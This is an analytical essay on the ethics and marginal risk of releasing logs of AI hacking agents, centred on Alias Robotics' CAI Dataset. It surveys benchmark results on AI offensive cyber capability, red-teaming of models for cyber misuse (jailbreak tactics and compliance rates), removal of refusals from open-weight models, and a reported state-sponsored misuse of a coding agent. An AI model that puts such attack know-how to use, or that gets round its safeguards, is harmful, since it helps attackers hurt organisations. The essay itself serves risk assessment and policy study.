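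The dataset may also suit its intended customers poorly. A computer with no internet connection cannot send logs to Alias Robotics, so sessions from the most isolated networks should be almost entirely missing. Collecting the logs has created another store of sensitive information. Someone who uses CAI with a private model avoids sending prompts to an AI company but still sends the log to Alias Robotics by default.

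Mayoral-Vilches also thinks the logs could help researchers study attackers, for example by measuring how soon people try to exploit a newly announced flaw or which industries they target. He has already found that the flaw users mention most often dates from 2019, which suggests that old, unpatched systems deserve more attention than the latest discoveries. Such findings are useful to defenders, but they are a better argument for publishing statistics than for licensing logs, because the company could run the studies itself and release the results, as it did with this one.

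The need for private models also does not show that licensing is better than open publication. Ginige and colleagues made a similar argument for private models and published their training data, which a small hospital or charity can use without becoming a customer. Licensing is preferable only if restricting the logs prevents enough misuse or exposure to justify excluding those defenders.

### What the seller gains

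Alias Robotics sells the kind of product that Mayoral-Vilches recommends. Its *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) source code (technical report)* describes a security model called alias0, which the company offers to businesses and governments at €5 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Customers can run the model on an isolated network. The company also trains its models on the dataset, so it benefits from the logs even if nobody licenses them.

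Alias Robotics would have a commercial motive to restrict access even if the logs posed no danger. If it published them, competitors could train on them and customers would have no reason to pay. The decision to license them is therefore poor evidence that the company carefully weighed the risk of misuse. The commercial interest does not make the argument for licensing wrong, though, and a company that needs revenue may be more willing than a university to maintain a large collection for years.

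If the company published its license terms, outsiders could more easily tell whether it is only protecting revenue or also trying to prevent misuse. A business protecting revenue needs a price and a ban on resale. A business also trying to prevent misuse would probably check what customers intend to do, limit what they may release after training and turn some paying customers away. The public material describes the dataset sizes on offer and how to request a license, but none of these precautions.

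### Differences between the paper and the product page

The product page gives slightly lower totals than the paper, which an earlier count would explain. Other differences affect what the data is and where it came from:

| Subject | Mayoral-Vilches's paper | Alias Robotics' product page |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive material | 36.4% of prompts | 36.4% of sessions |
| Attacker-intent labels | Heuristic rules applied to prompts | The company's honeypots |
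| The figure of 123 countries | Locations of users' internet addresses | Locations of honeypots and telemetry probes |
| Consent | Collection by default, with an opt-out | "Operators control retention, residency and consent" |

The paper's account of the labels is more credible, because Mayoral-Vilches describes sorting the prompts people typed into the harness. An ordinary honeypot, a decoy system that records what intruders do to it, would record an attacker's incoming traffic but not the instructions the attacker gave to an AI agent. The company may well run honeypots for other purposes, but the nearly identical percentages, 20.1% in the paper and 20.0% on the product page, suggest that both describe the same labels.

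It matters to a buyer whether the records come from a honeypot or are prompts that a simple classifier has marked as hostile. Honeypot records would show how hostile intruders behave, and the target's consent would not be an issue, because the company would own the target. The marked prompts could come from a criminal, a licensed tester or a student, and the target could belong to anyone.

The statement about consent is more seriously misleading. Users can opt out, which gives them some control before a session begins, but Alias Robotics collects logs by default and decides who may license them. Neither the paper nor the product page explains how a user could withdraw a log after a customer has received it.

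Alias Robotics' *Scaffolds* advertises the company's newer harness, CSI, with "telemetry defense" and "no data leakage", but Mayoral-Vilches names CSI as a source of recent logs in the dataset. The advertised protection may apply only to data that other companies' tools would send, and paying customers may have separate terms. The company should state whether paying customers' sessions enter the dataset.

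Some of the paper's figures also need checking. The service that Mayoral-Vilches used to locate internet addresses placed 12,730 of the 16,768 at a default point in Vitoria-Gasteiz, the company's home city. He reports that, with that error removed, 85.7% of contributors are in Europe. Yet his table still counts 12,284 European addresses, although removing the misplaced ones would leave only about 4,000 addresses worldwide.

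The dataset seems to have attracted little public criticism since May 2026, and Alias Robotics does not appear to have changed its terms. The lack of criticism is weak evidence in the company's favor, because people without a license cannot inspect the sessions and many of the organizations in them probably do not know they are included. The company could let an independent auditor examine the 1,000-session sample under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could report how often the labels are wrong and how many sessions involve real organizations, without making any log public.

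## The case for withholding

Alias Robotics does not publish its hacking logs but supplies them to customers. Someone who favors withholding would say that even customers should not get them, because trajectories that could make a model better at hacking should stay with whoever recorded them.

### A release cannot be undone

A publisher has no remedy if a released dataset is misused, because people may copy it within hours. Even if every copy disappeared, a model trained on the dataset would keep what it learned. By contrast, a company can issue a fix for a faulty program it has published, and one that runs a model as a service can change the model or close the accounts of people who misuse it.

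Waiting can be the better choice even for a publisher who expects a release to do good. Suppose, for illustration, that over the next five years a release has an 80% chance of bringing a net benefit of 10 units a year and a 20% chance of doing net harm of 30 units a year. Releasing now has an expected value of (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 150) = 10 units. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, the publisher could wait and release only if the tests showed a net benefit. This would forgo the first year's benefit but avoid the harm, for an expected value of 0.8 × 40 = 32 units.

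All of that advantage comes from what the publisher learns. If it knows no more after a year than before, waiting cuts the value of the release from 10 to 8. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for waiting only if the publisher plans to measure the danger in the meantime. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if patient records are stolen from a hospital whose weaknesses a better tool would have found in time.

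The case for withholding is stronger when several groups hold similar material. If nine of ten groups judge a release too dangerous and the tenth goes ahead, the tenth has decided for all of them. The tenth is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger, so a group that is alone in wanting to publish should doubt its estimate.

### The losses fall on strangers

A group that publishes trajectories may gain citations, reputation or customers. If a criminal then uses them, the harm falls on a clinic or small business that has never heard of the dataset. Investigators would struggle to trace an attack to the data behind the attacker's model, so the publisher is unlikely to face a lawsuit or bad publicity. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and expect people to do too much of whatever causes it.

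Outsiders share the benefits too. A charity that tests its network with a better open model pays the dataset's publisher nothing, so a publisher could also undervalue a release. This makes the publisher's own interests a poor guide to whether to publish, and relying on them could lead to either too much or too little being released. The externality still favors caution somewhat, because publishers get at least some credit for the benefits and almost no blame for the losses. Victims also have no say in whether the material is used against them, unlike defenders, who can choose whether to use it.

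### Skill for people who could not read the logs

Few people could read a long hacking log and apply its lessons to a different system. Someone using a capable model may need to do little more than name a target. Training such a model takes skill and hardware, but one person can train it and then share it with thousands who could not have done so.

Early tests of hacking agents suggest why trajectories would be useful for training models to hack. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) reported that GPT-4 hacked 73% of a set of practice websites, while every open-source model tested failed on all of them. The best of these, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not use the website's responses to complete it. Trajectories record how an agent adapts to such responses. The paper predicted that further training would make open models capable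 of hacking websites. Zhuo and colleagues have since trained open-weight models on hacking sessions and reported clear gains on three CTF benchmarks.

Models also make attacks cheaper to repeat. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that a successful exploit cost $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert. These figures are rough, but an attacker can start a hundred copies of an agent far more easily than hire a hundred experts. If the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, no provider can cut it off.

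### A developer that excludes hacking material

Some developers try to keep hacking skills out of their models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built for coding, reasoning and agent work. The company says it curates its training data to exclude "exploit corpora, malware source, and operational tradecraft". It also trains Beam to refuse harmful hacking requests.

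The exclusion matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Fang and colleagues note that attackers can remove a model's refusals with further training. Knowledge the model never had is harder to add, because the attacker must find it somewhere. A public collection of hacking trajectories would be an obvious source, so withholding it makes the developer's exclusion more effective.

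It is unclear how thorough Beam's exclusion of hacking material is. Reflection AI says its safety filtering for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, removes duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work, so the exclusion of hacking material may apply mainly to later stages.

Beam can still hack. On 50 private CTF challenges from the security company Irregular, it solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. It beat every other Western open-weight model in the comparison. General skill at coding and using a terminal probably accounts for much of this. Reflection AI reports no comparison with a version trained on the excluded material, so the effect of the exclusion is unknown. The company rates Beam's cyber risk as limited, partly because Beam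 adds little to tools already available and partly because open release helps defenders.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) calls records of offensive decisions "inherently sensitive" because they contain attack techniques, details of targets and real evidence of vulnerabilities. For training security models, it proposes two substitutes: sessions on at least 50 deliberately vulnerable applications, and logs from client work with addresses and names removed. Both protect real targets but leave the attack techniques in the data.

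### Holding back part of the material

Other researchers publish their findings and withhold only what an attacker could use most directly. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, built a system that talks customer-service agents into breaking company rules, for example by canceling a flight the customer has no right to cancel. They redact the details of the attack from their public materials and share them on request with trusted parties the attack may affect.

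*FORGE* (2026) studies how planted documents can mislead AI research assistants. It withholds the finished documents and the scripts that produce them, and releases mainly evaluation code, overall results and a defense.

*Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes another attack on AI agents, adds a time limit to withholding. The researchers told the affected companies about the attack and gave them at least 90 days to respond. After that, they will supply the full attack material on request, for research use only. They published the defense immediately so that defenders would not have to wait.

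In all three cases the attack works on AI agents, so there are identifiable companies to warn and something for them to fix. No particular company is responsible for the general techniques in a hacking trajectory, so an embargo would have no obvious end date. But the trajectory's publisher can divide the material in the same way, as Dhakal and colleagues did when they released their harness and results but not their full logs.

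Practice is inconsistent. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, write that any release of offensive-security agents "requires strict access control", but they also say that their code, prompts and practice targets are publicly available. The danger may be small, since none of the 20 main targets is longer than 44 lines of code, but their stated rule has no exception for small dangers. They describe the published results as aggregate, so they may have withheld the full logs of their 600 runs.

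Some researchers publish all their data. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) releases its agents' trajectories under a license that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and presents them as supporting data for the study.

### The prompts withheld in 2024

Fang's group faced this choice early, and the reasons it gave changed from one paper to the next. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* says that the "potential downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits". It cites a custom in computer security of describing a method without the code or detailed instructions, so that defenders have time to respond.

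Two months later, Fang and colleagues gave agents public descriptions of 15 known vulnerabilities. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when allowed five tries, while nine other models exploited none. The group withheld its prompt "for ethical reasons" but offered it on request, adding that OpenAI had explicitly asked it not to publish the prompt. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), an overlapping team also withheld its code, citing OpenAI's request. OpenAI may have wanted to prevent misuse, avoid bad publicity or both, but none of the papers gives its reasons.

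It is hard to know how much protection withholding the prompt gave. Fang and colleagues presented the 91 lines of code in their agent, which exploited known vulnerabilities, as proof that such agents are simple to build. But they also suspected that the prompt was the main reason it outperformed another group's agent. If so, the prompt was the part most worth withholding. Either way, its value to an attacker has probably fallen as models have improved. Withholding it gained time, which is the only purpose of the custom they cited.

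### Distillation and the terms that forbid it

Some decisions to withhold have little to do with safety and instead concern distillation, in which a developer records a strong model attempting many tasks and trains a weaker model to imitate it. Trajectories from a commercial model can be used for this directly because they contain the model's replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for training competing models. These terms protect the companies' investment, since a rival could otherwise copy an ability for much less than it cost to develop. They would apply to logs of any task, not only hacking.

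These terms led Zhuo and colleagues to train only on sessions from open-weight models. They still produced capable hacking models, but without the best available teacher. With hints from walkthroughs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 46.4% of the CTF-Dojo challenges, while the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 33.9%.

A publisher can also worry that someone might use the data to distill a malicious model. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded network traffic and logs from 3,114 agent sessions, of which 416 involved misuse such as attacking a practice website. They sanitize the logs before release to reduce the risk of "malicious model distillation". Their license lets anyone reuse the data they created, so the protection depends entirely on the sanitizing, and they do not explain in their ethics statement what it removes.

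A publisher that cites distillation as a reason to withhold data should say whether it is concerned about a provider's terms or about misuse. Recording new sessions with an open-weight model whose license permits training would address the concern about terms, but not the one about misuse.

### What the terms mean for the CAI Dataset

OpenAI and Anthropic each account for about a fifth of the model calls in the CAI Dataset, by Mayoral-Vilches's count. Their restrictions on training may therefore cover around two-fifths of the calls.

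A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. The account holder for a session accepted the provider's terms, but a company that later licenses the log may not have. Many security firms have their own agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, and whether these cover outputs that somebody else obtained depends on the wording. A firm that breaches its agreement could lose access to models it uses every day, so it has good reason to check what the agreement covers before training on the logs. Alias Robotics should do the same for the models it trains itself.

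The restrictions apply only to the replies and commands in a trajectory, but those are the parts a developer wants a hacking agent to imitate.

Alias Robotics can evidently tell which provider handled which calls, so it could probably offer an edition without the two companies' replies. That would reduce the contractual problem, though it might remove some of the best sessions. It would do little for safety, because around three-fifths of the calls would remain and an attacker could learn from them just as easily.

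### Checking results without the logs

Withholding makes research harder to check. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which tested how well language models gain administrator rights on Linux machines, left out rival systems partly because their source code was unavailable. In the same paper in which they withheld their own prompt, Fang and colleagues could not explain why another group's agent performed worse, because that group had not released its details.

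Supplying material on request answers part of this objection, but only while somebody replies. Researchers change jobs and abandon email addresses, so a university archive would be more reliable than they are. Outsiders can also check many results by running a published agent on published targets. The original logs matter most when nobody can recreate the target, or when a reader suspects that the agent found the answer by cheating. An independent reviewer could inspect the logs in private in those cases, though one reviewer will miss errors that many strangers might catch.

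Nakash and colleagues raise a broader objection, that "security through obscurity", or keeping a system safe only by hiding how it works, is an inadequate defense. This is a good reason to tell people about a weakness, but a weaker reason to publish training data. A hospital has to repair its servers whether or not hacking logs are public, and withholding the logs does not imply that the repairs are unnecessary.

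### Who keeps the skill

A company that withholds its data can still use it. Alias Robotics trains its own models on its logs, and the companies that host models handle every session that runs through their services. If everyone else holds back, a few firms could have the best material for building hacking models. Small companies and independent researchers would then depend on those firms' models, which come with the firms' prices and rules and sometimes refuse legitimate security work.

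Supporters of withholding can reply that a few firms are easier to supervise than thousands of private copies. A firm that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and give vetted defenders special access. This argument is persuasive only if someone also supervises the firms. A firm that considers its logs too dangerous to publish but sells a model trained on them should explain what stops the model from passing on the same skill.

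Reflection AI takes a more consistent position. It publishes its model's weights so that the benefits of AI spread "across many individuals rather than concentrated among a few", but says it keeps collections of exploits out of training. If it excludes them as thoroughly as it says, the company gives up the same advantage it denies others.

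## The argument that the capability already exists

Lin and colleagues defended releasing their hacking agent partly by arguing that it added little risk beyond what other people had already released. Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar argument for releasing a collection of logs, as does Reflection AI for model weights. The argument can apply to all three kinds of release because it is mostly about what misusers already have.

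### The argument in full

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who want to misuse the material can already get an equivalent capability elsewhere.
2. A release that gives misusers nothing new causes little additional harm.
3. The release has real benefits for defenders and researchers.
4. The benefits therefore decide the matter, and the publisher should release.

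The dispute is over whether misusers can already get an equivalent elsewhere. Hardly anyone denies that a release does little harm if they can. Two models with the same test score are not equivalent for a criminal if a company hosts one of them and can close the criminal's account.

The argument can also weaken the case for publishing, because if an equivalent is so easy to get that misusers gain nothing from the release, defenders may gain nothing either. The argument works best when misusers can get the capability and defenders can't. That happens when a criminal can send a victim's details to any model but a hospital's security team has promised not to send such details to any outside company.

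In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe treat an attacker's chance of getting the knowledge even without publication as one factor among several. Others include whether attackers could absorb and apply the knowledge, and whether defenders have a remedy. They warn AI researchers not to assume that publishing their work helps defenders the way disclosing a software flaw often does.

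### Having it, getting it and using it well

People who say that a capability exists may mean that someone has it, that anyone can get it, or that anyone can use it well. A model that a company keeps private exists, but an outside attacker gains nothing from it. The attacker can get a hacking agent that anyone can download, but may still not know how to install it, choose a target or recognize when it has gone wrong.

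How much a release adds depends on who misuses it. A government's hacking unit probably has its own tools and logs, so public trajectories would add little. A skilled criminal might save months of work. A beginner would gain only if somebody else trained an easy-to-use model on the trajectories. Evidence that governments already have the capability doesn't establish how much a release would help a beginner.

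### Marginal risk is a difference

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 criminals can already get a capable hacking model and that each causes $50,000 of damage a year, or $10 million in total. A publisher releases a set of trajectories, which gives 30 more criminals a capable model and, through better training, raises the average damage to $52,000. The 230 criminals cause $11.96 million of damage a year. The marginal risk is the difference between the two totals, or $1.96 million a year.

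Newcomers account for $1.56 million of that, and criminals who already had a model account for the other $0.4 million. The publisher could truthfully say that the capability already existed, since 200 criminals had it, and a critic could truthfully reply that criminals with hacking models now do almost $12 million of damage, but neither statement settles whether to publish. The release does more good than harm if defenders who use it prevent $3 million of damage a year, but not if they prevent only $1 million.

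Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed a framework for analyzing this difference for open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists its six steps. They adapt easily to trajectories, and they show how much of the analysis is missing from the CAI paper:

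| Step | Question for a set of hacking trajectories | What Mayoral-Vilches offers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Who would misuse the logs, and for what kind of attack? | Mentions casual misuse but no particular attack |
| Existing risk | What harm would these people do without the logs? | Says that users were already producing such logs |
| Existing defenses | How well do defenders cope with that harm now? | No assessment |
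| Marginal risk | How much more harm would follow the release? | No measurement |
| Difficulty of defense | Could defenders stop the additional attacks? | Suggests using the logs to write detection rules and improve decoy systems |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions could be wrong? | None stated about misuse |

The CAI paper is not unusual in this. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, and found it insufficient to show how much risk open models add beyond older technology. They also found that researchers who disagreed had often examined different steps and made different assumptions. Two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

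Under that framework, a model adds minimal risk if it only duplicates what is already cheap and accessible, and only releases that exceed the best closed-weight models need the most intensive testing. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the best closed model is the wrong baseline for marginal risk, because a release could fall well short of it and still exceed anything a criminal can use freely.

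### Ten small releases

Even if every publisher measures marginal risk correctly, the total added risk can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hacking with AI causes 100 units of harm a year and that ten groups each publish a dataset that adds 5 units, for a total of 50. Each release complies with its group's rule against raising the harm by more than 5%.

| Release | Harm before it | Harm it adds | Increase |
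|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Fifth | 120 | 5 | 4.2% |
| Tenth | 145 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Eleventh | 150 | 7 | 4.7% |

All ten groups follow the rule, and together they raise the harm by half. A single group would have had to refuse to publish all ten datasets at once. The tenth dataset also looks safer than the first, although it does the same damage. The eleventh is more dangerous than any of the others and would have broken the rule if it had come first, but the earlier releases have made it acceptable under the rule.

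Later datasets might add less, because they would repeat much of what earlier ones contain. The tenth publisher could then correctly say that its release makes little difference. But this would be true only because nine others had already published, and some of them may have relied on the same argument.

A harness, a set of practice targets and a good open-weight model may each pose little danger alone, but someone who has all three can produce trajectories and train on them. Publishers who each consider only their own release will miss the risk of the combination.

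The more groups hold similar data, the more likely it is that one will publish it by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, analyzes the danger that one mistaken group decides for all the others. Suppose that ten groups hold similar datasets, that publishing any of them would do net harm, and that each group independently has a 10% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The others can then truthfully say that such data is already public, even though it was published by mistake.

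Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of such a group should defer to one another to some extent, for example by voting. Publishers of trajectories could at least consult other groups that hold similar logs before any of them releases its own. They could also agree on a fixed date and compare every later release with what was available then, so that each release doesn't raise the baseline for the next.

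The fixed baseline can lead a publisher to withhold data even when equivalent data is already widely available. Withholding another copy would not remove the existing ones, and it would deprive defenders of whatever benefit remains. A publisher making a single decision should therefore use today's baseline, but a conference or funding agency that sets a rule for many publishers should use the fixed one, because its rule will help determine what the baseline becomes.

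### Three claims in the CAI paper

Mayoral-Vilches claims that gathering the logs leaves the capability surface unchanged, but this is hard to reconcile with his claim that expert trajectories are the bottleneck. He also reports an "observable criminal-capability uplift", meaning that AI makes criminals more capable.

The claim about criminals is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because he attributes the uplift to AI agents and not to the dataset. A criminal who used CAI in 2025 got the agent's help whether or not Alias Robotics kept the log. But the evidence for the uplift is weak. Uplift, like marginal risk, is a difference, and he has no comparison with the same criminal working without an agent. His main example is the 90-minute session of hostile instructions, which shows what one user asked for.

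The main difficulty for the argument from existing capability is that it requires equivalent training data to have been available already, and Mayoral-Vilches's claims imply that it was not. He calls the dataset "the missing substrate" for several ways of training security models. He says that good training data needs to be large, reflect what real users do, and record many steps with tools, and that no public security dataset has more than two of these properties. He estimates that the collection contains about 65 times as many prompts as the next-largest security training set.

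The best way to reconcile the claims is to separate collecting logs from training on them. When Alias Robotics copies a log to its servers, no model improves, and every technique in the log came from a person or a model that already existed. In that narrow sense, collecting logs leaves the capability surface unchanged, and the bottleneck concerns models that somebody may train later.

This makes the three claims consistent but does not support the release. A publisher needs to know what will happen after people receive the data, and Mayoral-Vilches describes training as the most demanding of its intended uses. If the training works, some customers will have a better hacking model than they could have had otherwise.

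He could reply that the bottleneck has since disappeared, because the idea of it dates from PentestGPT in 2024 and general-purpose models have improved enormously since then. But customers have little reason to license expert trajectories if models no longer need them. A training set's benefit and danger both come largely from how much it improves a model, so its publisher cannot assume a large improvement when describing the benefit and a small one when describing the danger.

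The benefit can still exceed the danger if the improvement goes mostly to defenders. Mayoral-Vilches may believe this, since Alias Robotics chooses its customers. But then the case for the dataset depends on how well the company chooses them, and the claim that the capability already exists adds very little support.

### What restricted models can do

How much a new release could add depends on what is already available, and that has changed quickly. The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organization. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whether a model can carry out an entire attack.

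In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small and weakly defended company network. Less than eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range. Zero Energy has stronger defenses, and its designers did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one without human help.

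*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

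AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

The test was easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The models also have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a series of tests that included finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category, "elite".

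AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. Zero Energy therefore proves that OpenAI has a model that can break into a well-defended network, but not that a criminal can get such a model.

### What anyone can download

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones in cyber capability. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

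GLM-5.2 did best on short, self-contained tasks, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. It did less well when it had to plan a long attack, stalling at around step 11 of The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be somewhat more capable than they appeared in these tests.

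Price is not a major obstacle. At advertised rates, a full-length run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also places the model's hacking ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, but far behind that of the strongest closed models. In one of its benchmarks, a model must build the most powerful exploit it can for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 41% and Claude Mythos Preview earned 57%.

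GLM-5.2 already has a successor, GLM-5.3. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it as the best open-weight model on hacking tests. The model scored as well as the best closed models had 6 or 7 months earlier. This gap is longer than the one AISI found, but the two groups use different tests, so open models are not necessarily falling further behind.

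These results partly support the argument that the capability already exists. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model that handles many hacking tasks well and makes real progress on long attacks. But AISI has not reported that any open-weight model can finish The Last Ones, let alone Zero Energy. A dataset that taught an open model to finish either would give misusers a new capability, even though closed models already have it.

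### How often models comply

A capable model is less useful to a criminal if it refuses to help. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, September 2026) tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with hacking. The three work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model judged each reply, marking it as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

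The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing ordinary security questions protects no one, because developers lose help while attackers switch to a more permissive model.

The 44% figure measures a model's willingness to help more than the danger of that help. The judge decided whether a reply looked specific enough to use, which is a lower standard than showing that it worked. Each test was also a single question and answer, while a serious attacker would use a model as an agent over many steps.

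In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no bad intent. A careful misuser would have no reason to reveal their intent, so the second result is probably closer to what they would experience. Since people can also remove an open-weight model's refusals, as CAISI notes, any measured refusal rate is a weak guide to what they can get from it.

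Refusals matter more when a company hosts the model. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around hacking safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. Even so, people have misused closed models for serious attacks. Oathout and colleagues note that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 organizations in 2025. Some misusers can therefore get part of what the best closed models offer, though they risk losing their accounts.

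### A baseline that keeps moving

By late 2026, the claim that the capability already exists is fairly strong for trajectories recorded with older models. Claude Opus 4.5 handled about 13% of the calls in the CAI Dataset by Mayoral-Vilches's count, more than any other outside company's model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two of the strongest models in the logs, together handled less than 1%. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.5 on AISI's long attacks and came out about three weeks after the last logs he counted. Someone who wants to see how a model that capable attacks a practice target can now download one and record it.

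The human contributions to those logs are harder to replace. GLM-5.2 cannot reproduce the judgment of an experienced tester who noticed that the agent had misread a result and redirected it. If expert trajectories are the bottleneck, these corrections are probably the scarcest part of the collection, and open-weight models have done little to make them more available.

This argument does not apply to trajectories from the newest closed models. A log of GPT-6.2 Astra breaking into Zero Energy would show a skill that no open-weight model has publicly demonstrated. A publisher could not justify releasing the log on the grounds that OpenAI already has the model.

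A publisher could wait until open-weight models catch up. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months holds, an equally capable open model would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the closed models' recent jumps. It also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so a release that shortens the gap would leave them less time.

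Marginal risk then depends partly on how much sooner a release makes a capability available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wide access to a certain level of hacking skill would cause 6 units of harm a month, and that open-weight models will reach that level in six months with or without a given dataset. If the dataset lets someone reach it in four months, it adds 12 units of harm, plus any harm from giving defenders two months less to prepare. If the date doesn't change, the dataset adds no harm in this way. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Mayoral-Vilches estimates how far their releases would bring such a date forward. For a set of trajectories, that depends on how much a model learns from them.

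## What training on hacking trajectories adds to a model

The danger of publishing trajectories depends largely on how much training on them improves a model's hacking. Researchers measure this by testing a model on unseen tasks before and after training. Several groups have done so since 2025, and most found large gains. But they mainly trained small and medium-sized models and tested them on practice targets. Someone who wanted to misuse a model could also get some of the same gains without published trajectories.

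### Two training sets for one model

Zhuo and the same four colleagues ran both the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero experiments, which makes the results easy to compare. In each, they trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on 323 CTF challenges with the same harness. For CTF-Dojo, they wanted to know whether a few hundred verified sessions would be enough, so they used 486 in which other models had captured the flag on a working practice target. For Cyber-Zero, they wanted to know whether a model could learn without any target, so they used 9,464 sessions that language models had simulated from public walkthroughs.

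| Benchmark | Challenges | Solved before training | Solved after CTF-Dojo training | Solved after Cyber-Zero training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high-school level) | 91 | 60.0% or 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench (university level) | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench (professional level) | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All three | 323 | 20.3% or 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The model's starting score is uncertain because the CTF-Dojo paper gives 20.3% in its main table and 22.0% in its text. The Cyber-Zero paper also gives 22.0%. Training on the CTF-Dojo sessions therefore added either 11.6 or 9.9 percentage points. On the smaller estimate, the number of challenges the model solved rose from about 71 to 103, and half of the additional ones were at high-school level.

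The small difference between the two trained models suggests that if the researchers had withheld the 486 verified sessions, somebody with public walkthroughs could still have trained a model that solved about as many challenges. This would have taken roughly 20 times as many sessions, which require computing time but no access to a practice target.

In the same experiment, the CTF-Dojo score rose almost in proportion to the number of sessions, with no sign of leveling off by 486, so a publisher can't assume that a sample of a few hundred is harmless. The 1,000 sessions in Alias Robotics' sample may improve a model less on average, because the CTF-Dojo researchers kept only successes, but a customer could filter out the failures too.

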